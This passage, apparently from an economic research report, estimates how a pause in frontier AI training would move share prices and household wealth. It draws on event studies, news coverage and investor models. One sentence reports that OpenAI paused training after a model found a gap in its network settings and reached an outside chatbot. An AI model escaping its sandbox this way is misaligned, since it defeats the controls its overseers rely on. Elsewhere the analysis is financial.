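Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $118bn of other companies' obligations. Most of this, $105bn, supports a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. These guarantees weaken Damodaran's argument, reported by Finviz, that Nvidia is on the safer side of the AI boom because it keeps its customers' money whether or not they succeed. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia might have to cover part of it just as its own sales were falling. The $105bn is a maximum, though, and another tenant could take over at least some of the campus.

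### Cloud companies can stop buying

Hyperscalers bought $60.1bn of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter, 71% more than a year earlier and an annual rate of $240bn. If their share of Nvidia's sales stays the same, they will have to spend about $390bn on its products for Nvidia to meet its forecast for 2027. Their total capital expenditure will be higher, because they also pay for buildings, power equipment and other chips, including ones they design themselves.

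Cloud companies can cut this spending in a pause. Suppose one owns the 100 units from the earlier example, and each unit costs $1m and earns $400,000 a year after running costs. The fleet earns $40m a year. Expanding it by 50% while replacing worn-out units costs $57.6m, so the company has to find $17.6m elsewhere. If it stops expanding and only replaces worn-out units, Nvidia loses 80% of its sales, but the cloud company spends just $7.6m and keeps $32.4m.

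Whether shareholders gain depends on what the new chips would have earned. At a 10% discount rate, five years of income at $400,000 a year is worth about $1.52m. That is about $520,000 more than a unit costs, so shareholders lose that amount for each unit the company doesn't buy. At $250,000 a year, the income is worth only $950,000, which is less than the unit costs, so not buying it saves them money. Investors who suspect that cloud companies are overspending might therefore welcome a pause, which fits Roytburg's explanation of why some cloud companies' shares rose in September.

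A pause could leave cloud companies with no customers for some of the chips they already own. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to at least $269bn, or about $34bn a year on average. These contracts are part of the cloud companies' backlog, which is sales contracted but not yet delivered. The contracts protect the cloud companies only as long as Anthropic can pay.

Amazon and Alphabet also own shares in Anthropic, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Every 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15bn at the offer price and $22bn on 3 December. If investors lost faith in Anthropic's growth, Amazon and Alphabet could lose money on both their shares and their contracts.

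Most of the hyperscalers had big businesses before the AI boom, and a training pause would leave these largely intact. Alphabet and Meta make their money mainly from advertising, Microsoft from software and ordinary cloud services, and Amazon from retail and ordinary cloud services. Damodaran kept his Microsoft shares when he sold Nvidia.

In principle, an investor can value the older business separately and attribute the rest of the price to AI. For example, a company might have a market value of $3tn and an older business that will earn $100bn for shareholders next year. If those earnings grow 5% a year, the older business is worth $2tn, which leaves $1tn for AI. A pause that destroyed half of the AI value would then lower the share price by 17%. But if the earnings grow 6% a year, the older business is worth $2.5tn, which leaves only $500bn for AI. A one-point change in the assumed growth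 of advertising or software therefore halves the estimate of what investors are paying for AI. The businesses also overlap, since AI helps to choose which advertisements people see.

Specialist firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius have no comparable older business to fall back on. Debt increases the risk to their shareholders. If such a firm owns $100bn of equipment and owes $70bn, a 20% fall in the value of the equipment cuts the shareholders' stake from $30bn to $10bn. The equipment would still be worth more than the debt, but lenders might refuse to finance the next data centre.

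These firms depend on Nvidia for more than chips. Nvidia is a major investor in CoreWeave, and it has signed $32bn of agreements with specialist cloud firms that give it part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius jumped as much as 30% on the day Huang returned. Hyperscalers account for only 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Sales to its other data-centre customers, including these specialists, almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's growth therefore relies increasingly on customers that may find it harder than Microsoft or Alphabet to keep buying if investors become nervous.

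### Better models or wider use?

These prices don't show how much of the expected growth requires better models. In *King of AI*, an explainer on Nvidia's chips, Young attributes the company's dominance partly to a global race to build ever-larger models and expects chip demand to grow as companies compete to build more capable ones. That would make Nvidia very vulnerable to a training pause. But companies also buy chips to run existing models for users, and those purchases could continue.

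Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of its data-centre sales are for training and how much for inference, because they divide those sales by type of customer. Even the customers may not know when they order, because they can switch many chips between the two uses.

Suppose Nvidia's profit would otherwise stay at $363bn a year. If half of its sales depended on training new models, a permanent training pause would destroy roughly half of its value, or $1.8tn. If only a tenth did, the loss would be about $0.4tn. Investors could believe either and still pay $151.72 a share, because the price depends on total expected profit.

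The two sources of growth are also hard to separate in principle. If a hospital starts using AI next year, that counts as wider use, but it may start only because a new model makes fewer mistakes. If a pause kept that model from appearing, the hospital's demand for chips would disappear too. But a hospital waiting for the next model might settle for the current one once it knew that nothing better was coming. The balance between these effects would be easier to estimate from share price changes on days when investors learned something about the pace of new models and little about demand for existing ones.

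## How have share prices reacted to the prospect of slower AI development?

Researchers measure how news affects a share price with an event study, which estimates how far the price moved beyond what the overall market's movement explains. Most of the evidence on how share prices react to a possible AI slowdown comes from a handful of days between January 2025 and November 2026. Journalists and analysts explained the price moves on those days without running a full event study, so their explanations still need that test.

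### How an event study works

A researcher first estimates how the share usually moves with the market and then calculates the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move, which is close to zero. Suppose β is 1.5 and the share falls 3.4% on a day when the market falls 0.5%. The share would usually fall 0.75% on such a day, so the abnormal return is about −2.65%.

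If the share's unexplained movements have a standard deviation of 2% a day, a movement of 2.65% or more, up or down, will occur on roughly one day in five, so one such day is weak evidence that the event affected the price. Averaging over 25 similar events would reduce the standard deviation of this noise to a fifth. Researchers can also compare the event dates with placebo dates, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) does for US government bond yields around AI model releases.

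The main weakness of event studies is that other news may move prices on the same day. Statistical tests can show that a price movement was unusual, but not which piece of news caused it. Nvidia is also big enough to move the whole market, so subtracting the market's movement from the returns on AI shares removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) comes closest to a proper event study of the pace of new models. It covers 29 release dates of frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Before each release, it sorts American companies by their "AI beta", a measure of how sensitive their shares had been to AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Around the releases, the most sensitive shares did better than the least sensitive. This somewhat supports the premise that expected growth depends on more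 capable models. But investors also learn about prices, demand and competition from a release, so a missing release would not simply have the opposite effect.

The study's calendar lists DeepSeek's R1 model twice, on 20 January 2025, when the company released it, and on 27 January, when American investors reacted.

### The DeepSeek fall

R1, an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, came close to the best closed models. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. Nvidia lost about $590bn of market value that day, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

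*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that market commentators attributed the fall in share prices after R1's release partly to the model's low cost. Training R1's base model reportedly cost $5.6m, not counting earlier research and experiments, compared with outside estimates of $79m for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192m for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If a laboratory could make a frontier model so cheaply, analysts had probably overestimated future demand for chips. Most of the figures for DeepSeek's costs came from the company, and later analyses questioned them.

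The shock concerned how much computing AI progress needs, not whether developers would show restraint. Cheap training and a training pause could both reduce chip purchases, but cheap training lets laboratories build better models sooner. The 17% fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore some evidence of how much their price depended on expensive computing, but very little evidence of what investors would pay for Nvidia if progress slowed.

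It was also a poor forecast, since Nvidia's revenue rose from $44bn in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82bn a year later. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. A binding cap on training would prevent such a rise in the use of training chips, but not of chips that run models for users.

### The first trading day after Amodei's essay

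Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September 2026. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also said development needed to slow.

On Monday 14 September, the Philadelphia semiconductor index, the main index of chip makers' shares, closed down 5.9%. Nvidia closed down 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. The table compares these moves with Taboga's figures for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that Moonshot released in July 2026.

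| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 | Calls for a slowdown, 14 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% | −3.4% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% | −5.9% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% | +2% or more |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% | +2% or more |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% | +2% or more |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% | −0.5% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that cloud companies will keep building data centres as long as AI improves exponentially. If progress slows, they can "just digest what they have", keeping their revenue while spending less, which leaves them with more cash. He compared this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged when it cut back warehouse construction after the pandemic. Chip makers would lose sales as cloud companies cut their spending.

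Investors had already been complaining about the spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen 21% in 2026 by late July, amid concern that the company was falling behind despite capital expenditure of more than $190bn. Luria's account fits Amazon less well, since Amazon could also stop building but its shares were down 1% to 1.6% that morning.

The technology analyst Dan Ives doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up, and that China would not slow down. Roytburg notes that the Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised another $5bn that weekend.

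Ives's argument offers a second explanation for the gains at Alphabet and Meta, which both train their own models. Their shares fell sharply in July, when Kimi K3 gave them a strong new competitor, and in September they stood to gain if the leaders slowed down. But if most investors had shared his confidence in spending, chip shares should have held up. Luria's reasoning better explains why they fell, although he doubted that a slowdown was coming. The laboratories had announced no moratorium on training, and "until they say that," he said, "they're not actually slowing down".

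#### Oil, interest rates and a delayed listing

There were several other pieces of bad news that Monday. Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel after attacks on Saudi oil infrastructure. The yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders also saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates that Wednesday, and higher rates hurt fast-growing companies most.

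The day's trading suggests that oil prices and bond yields don't explain the fall in chip shares. Oil settled at $105.68, up only 1%, and the bond yield ended close to Friday's level. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite recovered more than half of its early loss, but the semiconductor index barely recovered. Higher rates should also have hurt software companies, yet an index of their shares rose 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026). Software shares had suffered from fear of competition from AI, so the calls for a slowdown are the most plausible reason they rose while chip shares fell.

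The prospect of a slowdown may not explain the full size of the fall in semiconductor shares. The semiconductor index was still up 84% over the previous year after the fall, and Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth, thought investors had a good reason to take some profits after the weekend. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, rose 14%, probably because of the dangers Amodei described rather than the slowdown he proposed.

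Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo. Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, links the fall to Altman's support for a slowdown, but notes that Altman had also said OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027. News of the later listing could have caused the fall by itself. In June, SoftBank had fallen more than 12% after a report that OpenAI was considering delaying its listing, according to reporter.gr's *«Βουτιά» στη Wall Street μετά τις πληροφορίες για αναβολή της IPO*.

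Falls of this size were not rare in 2026. On 23 June, when nobody had called for restraint, the Nasdaq 100, which tracks large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 3.3% and the memory-chip maker Micron lost 13.2% after a sell-off in South Korea, as Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reports. On 8 October, Nvidia fell nearly 3% after investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20bn lower than the company had indicated, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*. That fall was almost as large as Nvidia's fall when the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown.

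### OpenAI's training pause

Two weeks after the essay, investors could react to an actual pause. OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models because one of them had found a gap in the network settings and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI has no listed shares, so any reaction had to appear in the share prices of its suppliers, investors and competitors.

On Monday 28 September the S&P 500 fell 0.8%. Shares in Micron, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm fell by up to 8.7%, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), which named the pause as one reason for the poor mood. According to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026), Andreas Lipkow of CMC Markets said investors were again asking whether developers would have to slow down deliberately.

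Other agencies, in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move To The Downside As Treasury Yields Extend Surge* (2026), attributed the fall to oil prices and bond yields. The ten-year yield had reached its highest level since 2007. Nvidia rose 1.7%, but it had announced another $150bn of share buybacks, and a press report had suggested that China might let its companies buy some new Nvidia chips.

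Meta's fall of nearly 5% doesn't fit the pattern of 14 September. dpa-AFX attributed the fall to a defeat in court, while Xinhua linked it to a new AI project for business customers. Their disagreement over one share is a reason to have little confidence in any single explanation for the whole market.

The Wall Street Journal reported the same day that OpenAI was also shelving the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 29 September the main American indices fluctuated and closed slightly lower, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026). A weak reaction makes sense if investors expected OpenAI to resume training soon or its competitors to take over its customers. Neither outcome would affect demand for chips much.

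### The November slump

The largest losses came in November, when no laboratory had agreed to a binding pause. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2tn of market value since its October peak. Slightly less than $1tn of that loss came after the scandal around Huang began, so more than half came before it.

Investors worried about how much the AI industry was spending and borrowing. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reports that John Belton, a fund manager at Gabelli, said investors had begun to expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to peak in 2027 and fall in 2028. Such a fall would affect Nvidia much as a pause would, so some of the wealth a pause could destroy may disappear without one.

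Bond prices show these worries more clearly, because lenders don't share in a company's growth and care mainly about repayment. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, which it had issued in April, traded at about 72 cents on the dollar on 25 November. Huang's return had lifted Nvidia's shares by 31.5% two days earlier, but the extra yield investors demanded on the bonds of financially sound companies barely changed. Some of the jump in Nvidia's shares may have come from investors who had bet against the company and had to buy shares quickly to limit their losses.

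Fear of restrictions on AI contributed to the slump. AP (2026) reports that the Democrats' election victories had raised concern about AI regulation and possible halts to data-centre construction. The one-day loss of nearly $3tn among S&P 500 companies is the largest fall that anyone has attributed to AI policy, but it is weak evidence of how share prices would react to a training pause, because a new Congress affects much more than AI and President Trump, who could veto an AI law, had called the fears about AI a hoax.

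Anthropic went public in the middle of this slump, two months after Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slowdown, and its shares still sold above the price range it had set. Buyers may have believed that Amodei would slow down only if his competitors did. The shares reached their record three days after Anthropic announced its own training delay on 30 November. The delay evidently did not frighten investors much, though the record doesn't show that they welcomed it.

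### How likely did investors think a pause was?

If a piece of news changes only the chance of a pause, its effect on a share price is roughly:

percentage fall in the price = rise in the probability of a pause × percentage loss if it happens

Nvidia's 3.4% fall on 14 September is consistent with several different beliefs about a slowdown, and the share price alone doesn't show which one investors held. In the earlier example, Nvidia would lose about 64% of its value if its customers permanently stopped expanding, so the fall would correspond to a rise of about five percentage points in the probability of such a stop. If investors had in mind a mild slowdown that would reduce Nvidia's value by only 10%, the same fall would correspond to a rise of 34 points. The fall would also be consistent with investors being certain that all of Nvidia's future cash would arrive about four months late,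 at a 10% discount rate.

These estimates assume that the calls for a slowdown caused the whole fall. The true effect could also be larger than estimated, because good news on the same day could have hidden part of it. Taboga gives the same warning about his own figures.

Investors' comments suggest that they considered a binding pause unlikely. Giuseppe Sette of the analytics firm Reflexivity expected no major slowdown because China was in the race, and called any fall in AI shares "a buying opportunity". Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) notes that there was no consensus on what the slowdown would look like. No government had ordered one, and shareholders have never had to revalue these companies in expectation of a pause binding all the laboratories. The modest fall in September therefore doesn't show that shareholders would lose little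 from such a pause.

Long-run returns are also inconclusive. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures how sensitive American shares are to surprises in four kinds of news about AI risks, and tests whether the more sensitive shares earn different average returns. Sensitivity to only one kind, which the study links to the information and policy environment around AI, had a statistically significant effect on returns. That effect existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few investors were likely thinking about a training pause, so it probably reflects something broader than concern about a pause.

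On 14 September, more S&P 500 companies rose than fell, which is the best evidence that investors distinguish between winners and losers from slower AI development. A binding pause might produce fewer winners, because cloud companies would gain less from cutting construction if their AI customers could not pay for the computing they rent. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, pointed out in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* that leases, debt and power commitments would remain even if demand for computing grew more slowly than expected.

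## How much wealth would a pause erase, and whose?

Investors have never had to price a binding pause, so estimates of its cost must come from models. The simplest model has one company. Suppose it will earn $10bn in cash next year, and investors expect that amount to grow by 30% a year until year ten and by 3% a year after that. At a 10% discount rate, the company is worth about $817bn. Only $216bn of that comes from the first ten years, and the rest is the value of all later earnings, calculated with the perpetuity formula.

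Now suppose a pause stops growth for two years, so the company earns $10bn in each of the first three years. Its value depends on what investors expect to happen after the pause. The table also includes shorter and longer pauses.

| What investors expect | Value | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | $817bn | |
| Two flat years, then back on the original path in year four | $810bn | −1% |
| One flat year, then the same growth a year late | $752bn | −8% |
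| Two flat years, then the same growth two years late | $693bn | −15% |
| Four flat years, then the same growth four years late | $590bn | −28% |
| Two flat years, then 30% growth that still ends in year ten | $489bn | −40% |
| Two flat years, then nine years of 15% growth and 3% after | $275bn | −66% |
| No growth ever again | $100bn | −88% |

If the same growth starts n years late, the company is worth $100bn + $717bn / 1.1^n. The $100bn is its value without growth, which a delay doesn't change. Each year of delay reduces the second term by about 9%. The delay would have to last almost fifteen years to erase as much value as two flat years followed by slower growth of 15%. The loss therefore depends much more on the growth investors expect after a pause than on how long the pause lasts.

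Catching up is plausible if laboratories keep doing research during the pause and chips keep improving. Growth could be slower if strict rules outlast the pause, or if cheap competitors copy the existing models while nobody can release a better one.

### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled a pause partly to decide what to do with his own AI shares. In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed, and cheaper computing encourages more inference. When training resumes in 2030, regulation halves the rate of progress.

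His median result is an immediate fall of 27.8% in the S&P 500, or about $20tn.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semiconductors | $8tn | $4.5tn (56%) | $4.0tn (50%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22tn | $7.5tn (34%) | $5.2tn (24%) |
| Frontier laboratories | $3tn | $2.1tn (69%) | $1.9tn (64%) |
| AI applications | $4tn | $1.7tn (44%) | $1.4tn (34%) |
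| Other companies | $35tn | $4.2tn (12%) | $0.2tn (1%) |
| Total | $72tn | $20.0tn (28%) | $12.7tn (18%) |

More than a third of the loss disappears within a year, mostly among companies outside AI. McCluskey assumes that investors overreact at first, and that some who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell when lenders demand more cash. Lower interest rates probably help too. Without a pause, he expects AI companies to compete for enormous amounts of capital and push rates to about 11% in 2029, compared with about 7% with a pause.

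He also changed his assumptions one at a time to see how much each affected the result.

| Assumption | Range he tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How central AI is to economic growth | low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% |
| How much AI's near-term value depends on new training runs | low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| Growth in available computing capacity | 40% to 80% a year | 24.1% to 30.8% |
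| Progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Length of the pause | one to four years | 27.5% to 29.6% |

When he changed the first two together, the fall ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%.

The length of the pause barely matters here either. In the median case, AI companies lose about $1.8tn of revenue during 2028 and 2029, but their undiscounted losses up to 2040 total $543tn because revenue grows more slowly in every year after the pause. Even the mildest regulation in his tests holds progress to 75% of its unregulated rate. His figures therefore assume lasting restrictions after the pause, so a pause followed by a full return to the old pace should cost less.

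McCluskey's assumptions about growth make the $20tn hard to apply to today's market. Without a pause, he has the economy growing 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue reaching $200tn, about seven times the size of the American economy in 2024. He presents this mainly as what investors will believe by 2028, but they don't seem to believe it yet. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggests in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. Nvidia's price in early December implied hardly any growth after 2027, and a pause can't take away growth that investors haven't paid for. McCluskey's 56% loss for semiconductor companies looks high for a two-year pause at today's prices, because it is close to the 64% that Nvidia would lose in the earlier example if its customers stopped expanding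 permanently.

He also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble, so he attributes the whole fall to the pause.

One figure in the model's output is clearly wrong: an $839.5tn loss of market value for the AI sector. That is more than eleven times the value of all the companies in the model, and 7.5 times the model's $111.9tn estimate of the present value of lost revenue. The program apparently multiplied a total that already covered all years up to 2040 by a price-to-sales ratio, which would count future sales twice. The sector losses don't depend on this figure, since the four AI sectors lose $15.8tn between them, but the error is a reason not to rely on the decimals in the model's results.

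### Estimates of an AI crash

Other economists have modelled a collapse of confidence in AI. In such a crash, investors learn that customers will not pay enough for AI, whereas in a training pause customers still might. Crash estimates are therefore a poor guide to how far AI shares would fall in a pause, but they are more useful for judging how a given fall would affect everyone else.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario in which disappointing profits or productivity gains lead companies to cut AI investment sharply and asset prices fall steeply. According to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026), Petya Koeva Brooks, the fund's deputy research director, thought even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession. Bloomberg's economists modelled a 20% fall in the S&P 500 and a freeze on data-centre construction. Sofokleous10.gr's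 *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek version of their analysis, puts the cost at more than $1tn of world output.

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the IMF, considers a larger shock, comparable to the dotcom crash of 2000 to 2002, when the S&P 500 lost about half its value. Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026) reports her estimate of the effect on output, and an article carried by Ara reports her estimate of household losses. The Nightly's *ECONOMIST* republished The Economist's own calculation for a crash of that kind.

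| Estimate | Assumed shock | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg | 20% fall in the S&P 500 and a freeze on data-centre construction | US growth in 2027 falls from about 2% to 0.4% |
| IMF | Sharp fall in AI investment and asset prices | By 2028, output is 1.8% lower in the US and 1.1% lower worldwide |
| Gopinath | Fall in shares like the dotcom crash | US households lose over $20tn, and US GDP takes a hit of about 2.5 percentage points |
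| The Economist | Fall in shares like the dotcom crash | US household net worth falls 8%, and consumer spending falls by 1.6% of GDP |

McCluskey's figure, a 28% fall in share prices, is a little over half the size of the dotcom crash. If we scale down Gopinath's figures in proportion, American households would lose about $11tn and GDP about 1.4 percentage points. This is close to Bloomberg's result, although Bloomberg assumes a smaller fall in share prices and also counts lost construction.

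Gopinath expects a recession caused only by share prices to be short, according to Mint's *‘Hard to recover the investment’*.

### From shareholders to shops and lenders

Shares make up 21% of American household wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dotcom boom, according to *How markets could topple the global economy*, an Economist article in Mint. *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, puts the figure at 30% in 2024, so the two probably define wealth or share ownership differently. Many households that own shares never chose to invest in AI. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla make up 35% of the S&P 500 by Oliver Wyman's count, so a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about $35,000 in those seven companies. In McCluskey's median case, that saver would lose $27,800 at once and still be down $17,600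 a year later.

Foreigners hold about $18tn of American shares, so some of the losses would fall abroad. Taiwan and South Korea would also lose chip sales. Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 11% in 2026, largely because of demand for AI. Bloomberg's economists expect Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to lose the most in a crash.

Shareholders who feel poorer spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Eurasia Review's *Mysteries Of The AI Bubble*, an opinion article, uses the conventional estimate that households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose on shares. A 30% fall in the market would erase about $24tn and reduce spending by $720bn, or slightly more than 2% of GDP. But the Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks the effect has been only about 1 cent per dollar since the pandemic, because the rise in share prices has not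 made consumption unusually high as a share of GDP. The article responds that homeowners may regard their higher housing costs as consumption, although official statistics don't.

At these rates, the immediate loss McCluskey estimates would reduce yearly spending by $200bn to $600bn. If households respond mainly to lasting losses, it is better to start from the $12.7tn loss that remains after a year, which would reduce yearly spending by $130bn to $380bn, or roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of American GDP. Even these lower figures are somewhat too high for the United States alone, because foreigners would bear part of the loss.

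The same effect is already occurring in the other direction. Rosario and Pickert report in *Beyond chips, IMF warns AI wealth boom could fuel inflation risks* that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in June that gains on AI shares were encouraging people to spend more and adding to inflation. A fall in share prices would reduce that inflationary pressure and give central banks room to support the economy. In Bloomberg's scenario, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates three or four times.

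People who own no shares could still lose their jobs if shops sell less or data-centre projects stop. The Economist expects weaker consumer spending to hurt the American economy far more than lower AI investment would, because much of that investment pays for chips from Taiwan.

Lenders would lose money if borrowers could no longer repay them. The Economist considered a financial crisis unlikely because investors had mostly paid for the AI boom by buying shares, but companies have since borrowed much more. Georgieva says hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (those from borrowers with good credit ratings) rose from less than 1% to 10% within two years. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that debt had become an added worry since he and a colleague began warning of a bubble in October 2025.

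Some of the debt is hard to trace. Oliver Wyman expects more than $1tn of AI lending to come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. It also describes a $27.2bn data-centre financing by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl that combines several kinds of debt off Meta's balance sheet. It warns that banks may hold more of this risk than their reports show, as they did with housing in 2008. Bloomberg's economists are less worried. They expect more defaults but think the damage would look more like the dot-com crash of 2000 than the financial crisis of 2008.

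During a pause in AI training, a borrower with paying users might still repay its loans even if its shares fell sharply. Its lenders would face more risk if its only large customer were an unprofitable AI lab.

### Wealth that would have disappeared anyway

If shares are overvalued, only part of the fall after a pause is a cost of the pause. Suppose the $72tn in McCluskey's model would have dropped by 20% without a pause, to $57.6tn. If the pause lowers the same inflated expectations that the correction would have, the total falls to $52tn and the pause costs only $5.6tn. If the pause instead takes 27.8% off the corrected price, it costs $16tn. The lower figure is more plausible if shares are overvalued because investors expect too much from future models, since a pause would lower those same expectations. If they are overvalued for another reason, such as cheap credit, the cost would be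 closer to $16tn.

Economists disagree about whether there is a bubble. Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble". Furman keeps changing his mind but leaves all his savings in a global stock fund. Gopinath expects a correction but says nobody can know when it will come.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that a bubble can leave something valuable behind. In his model, AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more of it than workers would, which eventually lowers interest rates. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with so much that the resulting saving keeps interest rates low and the capital worth holding.

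Investors who value shares correctly will not move the economy from the first state to the second. Too much optimism can, because high prices encourage companies to build:

growth rate of capital = ψ × log(q) − δ

Here q is the market price of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. Capital has stopped growing in either final state, so q must be at the level where new investment just replaces the capital that wears out. The higher prices of the boom therefore cannot last, even if the boom succeeds.

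When results disappoint investors, they lower their expectations and prices fall. If companies have built enough by then, the equipment stays and wages remain higher, even though workers receive a smaller share of total income. If prices fall too early, the economy returns to the first state. In both cases, the capitalists who paid for the boom bear the losses from the fall in prices.

This supports leaving part of the shareholders' losses out of the cost of a pause, but it also suggests a cost that share prices don't show. A pause that ended the optimism too early could prevent wages from rising. Caballero does not model a pause, and his numerical example is only illustrative, so it can't show whether the economy has already built enough. A training pause that let companies keep building for inference would do less harm to wages than a moratorium on data centres.

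A pause might also protect some wealth. Georgieva warns that a serious incident involving a frontier model, or a major cyberattack, could damage confidence and threaten financial stability. If a pause prevented such an incident, shareholders would avoid losses, and none of these estimates of a pause's cost account for that.

### Companies that AI threatens

In February 2026, investors sold shares in companies that they thought AI might replace. The latest wave of selling began after Anthropic released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*. Shares in insurance brokers fell because of a program connected to OpenAI, those in wealth managers because of one from a little-known startup, and those in logistics firms because of a press release from a former karaoke company with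 less than $2m in quarterly revenue. Later that month, the research firm Citrini published an imagined history of an AI-driven crisis in 2028. Delivery, payment and software shares fell on 23 February in response, according to 권, in *[전문] 시트리니 리서치의 '2028 글로벌 인텔리전스 위기' 보고서 ③*.

A pause could restore some of this lost value, and the rise in software shares on 14 September suggests that investors agreed. But the tools that caused the February losses would stay in use during a training pause, so threatened companies would gain only from the absence of better ones. Their shares may also have fallen too far in February, in which case they could recover without a pause.

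The gains would probably be small compared with the losses. In McCluskey's model, companies outside AI would have to rise in value by more than a third to offset the losses the AI sectors have not recovered after a year, and only some of those companies compete with AI.

Big technology companies themselves lost nearly $1.5tn in the weeks before mid-February, because investors doubted that their spending would pay off. Some investors feared that AI would earn too little, while others feared that it would destroy whole industries. A pause would partly ease both fears, since it would give hyperscalers a reason to spend less and threatened companies more time to adapt.

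Private-credit funds could both lose and gain from a pause, because they finance data centres but also lend to software companies that AI could harm. In Citrini's fictional scenario, AI agents take over customer service and a large software company breaks the terms of a $5bn loan. In reality, private-credit firms were among those whose shares fell in February. A fund with many software loans and few data centres might benefit from a pause.

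### Lost wealth and lost output

Share prices can fall by $20tn without the world producing $20tn less. If prices fall only because investors demand a higher return, companies make the same products and earn the same profits as before. Today's owners lose, but people who buy shares later get the same future cash for less money. Even when a company does lose profits, somebody else may gain part of them. If a pause stops a laboratory from taking customers from a software company, the software company keeps part of the profit that the laboratory would have earned.

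The drop in output is therefore much smaller than the drop in wealth. The IMF's crash scenario would lower American output by roughly $600bn a year at the economy's present size. Adding this to the loss on shares would be wrong, because share prices already include the profits that companies would lose.

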